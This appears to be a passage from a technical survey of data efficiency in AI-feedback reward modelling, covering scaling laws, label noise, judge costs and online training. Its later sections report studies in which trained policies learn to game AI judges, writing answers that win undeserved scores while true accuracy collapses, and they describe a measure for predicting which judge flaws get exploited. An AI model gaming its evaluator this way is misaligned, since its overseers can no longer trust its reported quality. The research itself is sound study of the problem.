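To measure how reward models improve with data, researchers need many datasets of different sizes and a reliable measure of the resulting policy, which is very expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs, and "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them. The gold model's score counted as the true quality of an answer. The set-up was meant to imitate RLHF, but it more closely resembles RLAIF with a judge that is right by definition.

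With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers also tested whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps. Training for four passes over the same pairs did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many pairs raised it substantially, so the proxies needed more distinct pairs.

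The same experiments produced formulas for over-optimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. In best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score changes as

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and in reinforcement learning it changes as

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

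The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the best policy picks from about 150 answers and gains 1 unit of gold reward, and picking from more makes the result worse. If a better proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.20, the best policy picks from about 1,400 answers and gains 1.25 units. Better labels therefore make each step of optimisation more effective and let the policy take more steps before quality falls.

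Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but they could not find a simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

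Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that RLHF benefits less from additional data and computation than pretraining does. Their experiments showed weak returns in training the policy, which is not evidence that extra preference labels are of little use. In training on more than 200,000 prompts, the policy's reward kept rising while its results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Sampling more answers per prompt helped mainly up to four answers. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports worse performance when developers added more newly collected prompts to policy training.

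The reward model, by contrast, kept improving with more data. Hou and colleagues trained it on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, it is better to have more questions with fewer solutions each. For example, 55,000 solutions are more useful as five answers to each of 11,000 questions than as 40 answers to each of 1,375. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not fully apply to judgments of taste. Still, it suggests that a team with a fixed number of judge calls should spread them over many prompts.

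### A formula for the returns

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the rule for data that Gao and colleagues had lacked. Their argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and contains no information about any others. The most that a policy can do is pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. If only a share $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move no further than a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the average gain $\Delta$ obeys

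$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The researchers also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order. Under the formula, the right amount of optimisation increases with the number of labels, because $K$ should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. With $p$ at 0.01, 10,000 pairs would support a divergence of about 4.6 and 100,000 pairs about 6.9. Stopping earlier wastes some of the labels, and going much further risks over-optimisation.

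They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and much smaller models as students. The number of pairs ranged from 600 to 300,000, always with 300 per prompt. For each student, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ selection reached on 128 new prompts. The curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. A straight line in $M$ fitted much worse. For the smallest student, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general shape.

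The fitted curve shows how much of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 pairs a smaller dataset would deliver.

| Pairs | Share of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 100% |

Half of the improvement comes from the first 10,000 pairs and the other half from the next 290,000. The curve has no ceiling, but each further tenfold increase adds slightly less than the one before. The curve fits well from its starting point of 600 pairs, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely. The students were newer and larger base models, which may explain the difference.

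The experiment has limits that matter for RLAIF. Its judge was correct by definition, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. They added labels only by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the table does not separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. If Hou and colleagues' finding applies, spreading the same number of pairs over more prompts would have given better results.

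### Larger datasets in practice

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset of about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Each pair consisted of two replies to one post, and the reply with more net votes counted as the better one. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured their loss on three kinds of test. On tests involving answers with planted errors or other hidden flaws, models of all sizes kept improving as the data grew. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not learn to generalise. On tests of which answers people or GPT-4 preferred, models of all sizes soon stopped improving with more data.

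Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three public preference datasets of very different sizes. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the last column shows its results when it was trained on the forum votes first. Arena Hard is a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge. For this benchmark, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same policy.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after forum votes |
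|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes on chat answers | 63.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Correct mathematics answers | 71.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 71.6 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.7 | 62.9 | 74.0 |
| Arena Hard | 65.9 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 70.3 |

The reward model trained on over a hundred times as many pairs predicted human votes only three points better, gained eight points in mathematics, and lost almost ten on harmlessness. The three datasets also differ in content and labelling, so the columns don't show the effect of size alone. For example, harmlessness presumably fell because the largest dataset contains labels that conflict with that test.

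The last column shows data efficiency more clearly because it compares the same 7,000 pairs with and without earlier training. A reward model trained on the forum votes and then on 7,000 pairs beat one trained on 100,000 pairs without the votes on four of the five tests. The 15 million votes had already been cast for other reasons, so a project with an expensive judge could use them to reduce the number of judge labels it needs.

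*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports the largest curated collection, 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. In the researchers' tests, adding 12 million public pairs with their original labels did not improve on a small initial model. After they checked and filtered the pairs, each addition improved performance. In an early run, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

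Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that when a group of language models filtered the extra pairs without human labels to guide them, the average score rose by only 0.1 points. This is a reason for caution about RLAIF, though they suggest that their judges may have been too weak. Judges have since become much better at spotting wrong answers, so the same test might turn out differently now.

Other recent projects used between a hundred thousand and half a million pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They were trained on about 420,000 pairs. GPT-4o labelled 80,000 of these, and programs that check answers helped produce many of the rest. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports using 164,062 pairs. Public datasets vary more widely in size. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic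 Alignment* (2025), MultiPref has 9,413 pairs with human labels, while PersonalLLM has 263,256 with AI labels. These sizes reflect the data developers had or could afford, and few developers tested whether a smaller set would have been enough.

Richer labels can reduce the number of pairs needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) added an estimate of each preference's strength, based on how far the annotators agreed. With about 30% fewer pairs, the resulting reward model scored as well on RewardBench 2 as one trained the ordinary way. A judge's soft labels contain similar information at no extra cost, if the judge is well calibrated.

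### What random errors cost

If a judge makes mistakes independently of each other and of the content of the answers, a simple calculation shows how many extra labels it takes to make up for them. In the simplest kind of reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, training is a logistic regression: the model learns how much weight to give each feature of an answer from how often answers with that feature win. Take a single feature, such as naming a source, and suppose that the answer with the source is truly better in a share $q$ of pairs. A judge that is right with probability $a$ will choose it in a share $q'$, where

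$$2q'-1 = (2a-1)(2q-1).$$

The errors shrink the visible advantage by a factor of $2a-1$. Random variation in the average of $n$ labels shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To make the weaker signal stand out as clearly as before, the number of labels must therefore grow by about

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 55%. With a perfect judge, about 400 labels are enough for the advantage to be twice its standard error. A judge that is right 78% of the time, like the large one in the summarisation experiment, chooses the answer with the source in only 52.8% of pairs, so it needs about 1,280 labels, 3.2 times as many as a perfect judge. The extra-small judge, which is right 62.7% of the time, chooses that answer in 51.3% of pairs and needs about 6,200 labels, 15.5 times as many as a perfect judge. On this measure, 92,000 labels are equivalent to about 29,000 perfect ones if they come from the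 large judge and about 5,900 if they come from the extra-small judge.

The cheaper labels can still save money. At 2023 prices, the 3.2 large-judge labels needed to match one always-correct label cost about 19 cents, compared with 67 cents for one human label. Human labels also contain errors. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, the earlier calculation puts each person's accuracy at about 85%, which gives human labels a factor of 2. The same calculation raises the large judge's accuracy to about 90%, which lowers its factor from 3.2 to 1.6. By this rough estimate, a judge label is worth at least as much as one person's, which fits the nearly equal results of the two policies.

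Losing most of the effective labels also does less than proportional harm, because each additional pair adds less than the last. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, cutting the number of pairs from 92,000 to 5,900 would lose about half of the improvement gained since 600 pairs, and cutting it to 29,000 would lose a fifth. The same kind of curve still fitted when they trained students on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. Most of those errors fell on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, where a wrong label does less damage than the calculation assumes.

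Lee and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the extra-small judge beat the baseline 68% of the time, and the one trained with the large judge did so 71% of the time, a difference that was not significant. After correction for length, both beat it 59% of the time. A judge that was wrong on more than a third of the pairs therefore trained a policy about as well as a much better judge did. These results cover only summarization, but that is also the task on which the two judges clearly differed in how often they agreed with people.

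A judge that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because $(2a-1)^2$ in the formula is 1 in both cases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues applied a similar idea to the 14 million pairs they had discarded. They took the pairs whose labels seemed wrong, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Labels that are right half the time are useless, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that leaving out unreliable pairs gave better results than training on all of them.

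### Errors that more labels reinforce

Some of a real judge's mistakes are systematic. Suppose people do not care about length, but the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and a reward model can hardly detect the tendency. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point, and the model will almost certainly learn to favor longer answers. Additional labels make the estimate of the judge's preferences more precise, but they do not correct for the difference between those preferences and people's, so the factor of $1/(2a-1)^2$ does not apply to systematic mistakes.

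Reinforcement learning then makes the damage worse. A small reward for length matters little when the two answers in a pair are similar in length, but the policy can write longer and longer answers. Gao and colleagues describe how this can happen even when the labels are right. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may extend the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. They had seen such overlong answers in other experiments. In the summarisation experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters for the baseline, 164 for the RLAIF policy and 161 for the RLHF policy, so human labels had much the same effect as AI labels. The corrected win rates show that a good part of both policies' apparent advantage was associated with length.

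More data can nevertheless reduce a reward model's reliance on length if the model's preference for longer replies is stronger than the one in the labels. Wang and colleagues found this pattern early in training, when their models were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer reply had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second kept rising. Length is an easy feature to learn, and the models needed many examples of good short replies before they learned better features. The correlation between length and the models' choices fell during training but remained above the correlation between length and the votes.

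Length bias can thus come from the reward model or from the judge. More labels help reduce the reward model's own bias because they contain counterexamples, but they cannot correct bias from the judge, which mislabels the counterexamples too. A team can tell the two apart by comparing how often the longer answer wins in the judge's labels, the reward model's choices and a sample of human labels. If the judge favours length more than people do, the money is better spent on changing the judge or its prompt than on more pairs.

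The same bias can distort measurements of how much additional data helps. As the 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM* model saw more data, it chose shorter answers. Its results on Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to look for concise answers, improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, they peaked at 600,000 pairs. If the same judge supplies both the training labels and the test verdicts, a policy that has learned to write at that judge's preferred length will score higher with every batch of labels, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

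## Scoring answers with the judge during training

A direct judge reward is the score the judge gives each answer as the policy produces it. This method needs no stored preference pairs or reward model, but the judge must run throughout training, and its errors go directly into the reward that the policy is trained on.

### From a rating to a reward

Lee and colleagues prompted the judge to rate each summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). They did not use the single number that the judge would have written. They took the probability of each of the ten ratings, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the average rating:

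$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y).$$

A final step maps this average to the range from −1 to 1. In the example about the South African president, the judge might rate the Ramaphosa answer 7 with a probability of 0.2, 8 with 0.5 and 9 with 0.3. The average is 8.1, which becomes a reward of 0.58 if the mapping is linear. If the Zuma answer averages 2.7, its reward is −0.62. Averaging also distinguishes between answers that have the same most likely rating. If the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the most likely rating would still be 8, but the average would be 7.8 and the reward 0.51.

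Lee and colleagues tested this reward on summarization with the extra-small judge, which was the same size as the policy. They trained a second policy using a reward model trained on the same judge's comparisons. Human raters compared the two policies' summaries.

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge reward against the baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Reward model against the baseline | 68% | 59% |
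| Direct judge reward against reward model | 60% | 56% |

Training on the small judge's direct scores matched the standard method with the large judge, which produced a policy that won 71% of comparisons with the baseline. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with the direct reward beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same model in that experiment, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

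Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. First, a reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge. Second, it goes stale, because it learned from answers written before reinforcement learning and the policy's answers look less and less like those as training continues. A general-purpose judge has not been fitted to one policy's early answers, so it should go stale less. The experiment cannot separate the two reasons. Position bias may also have contributed, since it badly affected the extra-small judge's comparisons but cannot affect a judge that reads one answer at a time.

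The direct reward probably took little extra computation in this experiment, because the reward model was as large as the judge and the judge only had to produce one set of probabilities per answer. The number of calls to the judge matters more when the judge is much larger than the policy.

### Counting the judge calls

In a GRPO run with 500 steps, 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, the policy writes 512,000 answers. Scoring each answer once takes 512,000 judge calls.

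The judge can instead compare answers in pairs. A group of $n$ answers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 28 for eight answers, so comparing every pair once across the run's 64,000 groups takes 1,792,000 comparisons. Doubling the group size to 16 doubles the number of scores but raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training with four answers per prompt, which takes six comparisons. Each answer's reward is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

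Some schemes save judge calls by comparing only some of the pairs. According to *IRPM* (2026), a knockout tournament needs roughly $n \log n$ comparisons, and comparing every answer with a single reference answer needs about $n$. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that a scheme of three repeated tournaments used 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28 and cut training time from 89 to 68 hours.

| Method | Calls per prompt | Calls in the example run |
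|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 8 | 512,000 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 1,344,000 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 1,792,000 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 3,584,000 |

At the 2026 prices given earlier, 512,000 judgments would cost about $10 to $100 with a typed decision model and about $160 to $3,600 with an ordinary judge that also writes an explanation. Judging every pair of answers once would multiply these costs by 3.5, or by more if input text is billed, because each call contains two answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware.

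A reward model needs the judge only for labelling, which took 184,000 comparisons in the summarisation experiment. The example run would make that many single-answer calls in its first 180 steps. At that rate, using the judge directly as the reward takes fewer judge calls than labelling if the run is shorter than 180 steps, and more if it is longer.

### Why comparisons can be worth their price

Scores often tie, and a GRPO group whose answers all get the same score adds nothing to the update. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes tracking, during training, the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are identical.

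*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 tied on about 60% of 7,000 pairs of answers when it rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, but on only 4% when it compared the two side by side. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although one answer was better by the benchmark's own measure. GPT-5's direct comparison picked a winner in 98% of these pairs, and its accuracy on them was 78.5%.

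A stronger judge does not necessarily give fewer tied scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares two judges on descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The stronger judge ranked the attempts more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately. It scored most attempts either 0 or 9, so half of the pairs tied, compared with under 3% when it ranked them.

The probability-weighted average should break many of these ties without extra calls, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used it for this purpose. If the judge does not provide token probabilities, developers can pay for comparisons or accept wasting some sampled answers. In the experiments in *Tournament-GRPO*, single-answer scoring was the cheapest method but gave the weakest results, while tournaments scored six points higher than the full set of comparisons.

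Comparisons also have a drawback. A consistent judge that ranks eight answers gives them win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the answers differ greatly or hardly at all. A trivial difference therefore affects the policy update as much as an important one. Scores include the size of the difference, but standard GRPO discards it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group scores 8.1 and the other half 8.0, the advantages are the same as if the halves had scored 9 and 2. For this or a related reason, some researchers who use judge scores as rewards leave out the division.

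Win rates within a group always average one half, so they also cannot show whether the policy is improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues had to track its progress by comparing its answers with a fixed set from GPT-4o.

### Judge scores in place of an answer key

Mathematics problems are a useful test of direct judge rewards because researchers can check the policy's accuracy without the judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. One came from a typed decision model with about 26 billion parameters, built by their own company. The model received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the solution's final answer being correct. For comparison, they used the ordinary language model it was built on in the same way. They calibrated both judges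 beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, though their tests suggest that about 100 would have been enough.

Each run lasted 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 25,600 answers in total. The researchers asked the judge about each answer twice, once for each order of the question's two options, so a run required 51,200 judge calls.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
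|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model as judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model's scores trained the policy about as well as the correct answers did. The decision model was better calibrated than the ordinary judge and better at ranking answers, but its lead in training the policy could be chance. One reason the lead wasn't clearer is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so being better at ranking right answers above wrong ones could only help in the other 43%.

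The judge was a weaker substitute for the answer key on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor picked 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight and trained on them for 50 steps. Training with the answer key raised test accuracy to 75.3% and training with the judge raised it to 74.1%, although this gap too could be chance. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. The judge's reward, which also gave partial credit for correct early steps, averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a much smaller difference than between the answer key's rewards of 1 and 0.

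*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the policy as its own judge. After each solution, the policy was asked whether its answer was correct, and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of a base model with 4 billion parameters rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from an answer key. Since no other model supplied knowledge, much of this gain probably came from eliciting abilities the base model already had.

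As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce solutions that the judge would answer "Yes" to whether or not they were right. Averaging the scores of four different judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found solutions that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

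Training on a judge's score sometimes barely improves accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion, in 12 combinations. In every combination where Wang recorded it, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers to held-out problems as training went on. But average accuracy on those problems never rose by more than four percentage points, and under some judges it fell sharply. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same settings, raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but did not measurably improve the smaller policy's, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smaller policy.

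The judges' errors affected training after few calls. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge rejected the smaller policy's wrong answers at a rate that had fallen by 30% after about 900 scored answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family reached that point after about 3,200, and its rejection rate later settled 37% below where it started. For two judges of similar size from other families, the rate fell by 67% and 85%.

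Wang also found that accuracy on randomly sampled answers can overstate how much a judge improves a policy. In two combinations that Wang checked closely, this accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points in the first 50 steps, while accuracy on the policy's most likely answers hardly changed. The policy had become more consistent in giving its most likely answer, but it had not found correct answers to many more problems. The same thing happened early in training with rewards for correct answers, so it is not a sign of a bad judge.

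The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may explain much of the difference between these results. A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Agnihotri and Kapoor's two judges had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on the policy's answers during training, while Wang's had between 0.68 and 0.89 at the start. Wang's runs also tended to be less badly affected when the judge had a higher AUC. The starting policies matter too, because Wang's had already learned from 2,000 worked solutions to the same kind of problem, which left less for training to elicit than in Rentschler and Roberts's base model.

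### Judges that reason before scoring

Most uses of RLAIF have no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied general requests to a chatbot, using a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human opinion. It rated answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its ratings. They then used the smaller judges' scores to train policies on about 117,000 other prompts for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

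Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning. They learned to do this by reproducing the reference judge's reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

Every policy that trained with a non-reasoning judge was badly over-optimised by the end. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the reference judge fell, the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. With a larger judge, the reference score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. KL penalties of four strengths did not help, and neither did giving the judge a rubric (a list of grading criteria for each prompt).

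These judges had agreed closely with the reference judge before they were used in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the policies trained with the smaller, reasoning judge kept improving by the reference judge's measure. Another judge of that size learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning. It scored 85.1, but its policies were over-optimised. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore did not show which judge would work in training, presumably because the policy soon writes answers unlike those in the set.

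More reasoning helped. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from their judge sooner than those trained with the medium-effort judge, but they also over-optimised more severely. On average, both groups scored lower with the reference judge than policies trained with the high-effort judge. Judge size still mattered, since policies eventually over-optimised against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters too.

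The judge's reasoning took a lot of compute. A full run required at least 1.2 million scores, or eight times as many if the reported batch size counts prompts rather than answers. At 982 tokens per score, the judge generated at least 1.2 billion tokens. It ran on 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, as many as the policy needed.

The reference scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected roughly 100 answers from the best-scoring policy and found that all of them used a way of writing that got undeserved high scores from the reference judge. The policy had learned this instead of becoming better at carrying out requests. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against such answers did not solve the problem.

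The same answers also misled a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Arena Hard uses different prompts and compares answers instead of scoring them, so even agreement between two judges on two different tests was not evidence of quality. Policies that started from two other models did less well on Arena Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. When training used comparisons instead of scores, the policy with a non-reasoning judge was again over-optimised, while the one with a reasoning judge again scored highly by misleading the judges.

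### Why a judge's score cannot measure efficiency

One way to measure a judge's efficiency would be to count the calls until the policy reaches a given score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model that shows what is wrong with this. It treats the judge's score $J$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

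Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards answers of this kind, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. If the average score rises from 6 to 9, quality may have risen by three points, or fallen by one while the bias grew by four. Averaging more scores reduces the noise but not the bias. A second judge helps only to the extent that its biases differ from the first judge's.

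Liu, Yu and colleagues' results show that counting judge calls can be misleading. The low-effort judge needed fewer calls than the medium-effort one to reach a high training score, but the policies trained with it scored worse with the reference judge. Counting calls until a high reference score would favour the judge whose policy learned to mislead the reference judge.

A useful measure of efficiency needs an outcome that the judge does not determine. In mathematics, this can be accuracy on held-out problems. For summaries and dialogue, Lee and colleagues used human raters, so their 74% win rate is better evidence than a similar figure from a judge model, although length influenced the raters too. Such checks need to continue during training, because every further judge call makes the policy worse once true quality has peaked, and the judge's scores alone do not show when this happens.

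### Predicting over-optimisation before training

A team can test in advance whether a judge accepts bad answers of a certain kind. But the policy can only learn to exploit such a flaw if it sometimes writes answers of that kind. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

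$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the flaw, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of those flawed answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of flawed answers rewarded in each step. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge misses the second at a higher rate.

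Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges, which checked the policy's answer to each mathematics problem against the correct answer. They considered 14 known kinds of worthless answer. In the 12 runs where the policy learned to exploit one, the first kind it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's error rate alone would have identified that kind in six of these runs, and predicting from frequency alone in two. For six further runs with only two kinds each, the researchers recorded before training which kind they expected the policy to exploit first and roughly when, and all six predictions were right.

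By the time the policy clearly exploited a flaw, between 234 and 804 answers with that flaw had earned a reward, so the policy took about half as many steps to exploit a flaw with twice the exposure. Exposure predicted only which flaw the policy exploited first. Sometimes the policy later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted even more readily.

Over-optimisation occurred only on hard prompts, and GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

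$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The judges that the policies exploited initially accepted about 20% of answers on the hard prompts, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On the easy prompts they accepted about 64%, which gave an advantage of 0.7. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore affects training much more on a hard prompt, where few answers earn a reward. Removing easy prompts saves sampled answers, as described earlier, but it also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes.

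The check takes little compute compared with a training run. Testing 14 flaws on 471 problems takes about 6,600 judge calls, and Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy to measure how often each flaw appeared. One of their training runs used 76,800 answers. Wang looked for a more general warning sign in the judge's scores before training, one that would predict how badly the policy would exploit the judge. In a blind test on three new judges, the predictor chosen in advance did no better than plain AUC, but three judges are too few to settle the question.

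Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters. They had to add the flaws to its training data because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model had any of the 14 flaws. Runs without added flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The method also requires a list of flaws to look for. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the reference scores rose sharply only after at least 700 steps, so a sample of the starting policy's answers might well have contained no example of what the policy later learned to do.

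## Updating the models as labels arrive

Because a policy's answers change during training, labels on its early answers become less relevant. In offline training, a team collects all its labels once, usually on answers from the starting policy or from another model. In online training, it labels the current policy's answers and updates the models as the labels arrive. Using the judge's scores directly as rewards is an online method, but it requires a judge call for every answer. A team can instead keep a reward model and update it with a small stream of new labels. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a method of this kind matched offline training with less than a tenth of the labels.

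### Why labels on current answers teach more

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers advise the reader to check a recent source, and the judge prefers answers that do. A preference pair can show this preference only if exactly one of its two answers contains the advice. Among 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, about 20 do. If training on them raises the share of answers with the advice to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs include about 180 such pairs, and at a share of 50% they include about 500. With offline labeling, every pair comes from the starting policy, so the rate stays at about 20 per 1,000.

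Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem about DPO. They use a quantity called coverage, $C$, which compares how much the relevant features vary in the best policy's answers and in the sampling policy's answers. If the best policy gave the advice half the time, $C$ would be about 25 in the example. To bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best ones, offline training needs in the worst case at least about

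$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels. Online training needs about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $R$ limits how far the best parameters can be from the starting ones. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, this gives 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 online. Online training still needs a first batch large enough to contain some useful pairs, but it does not have to reach high precision with the starting policy's uninformative answers.

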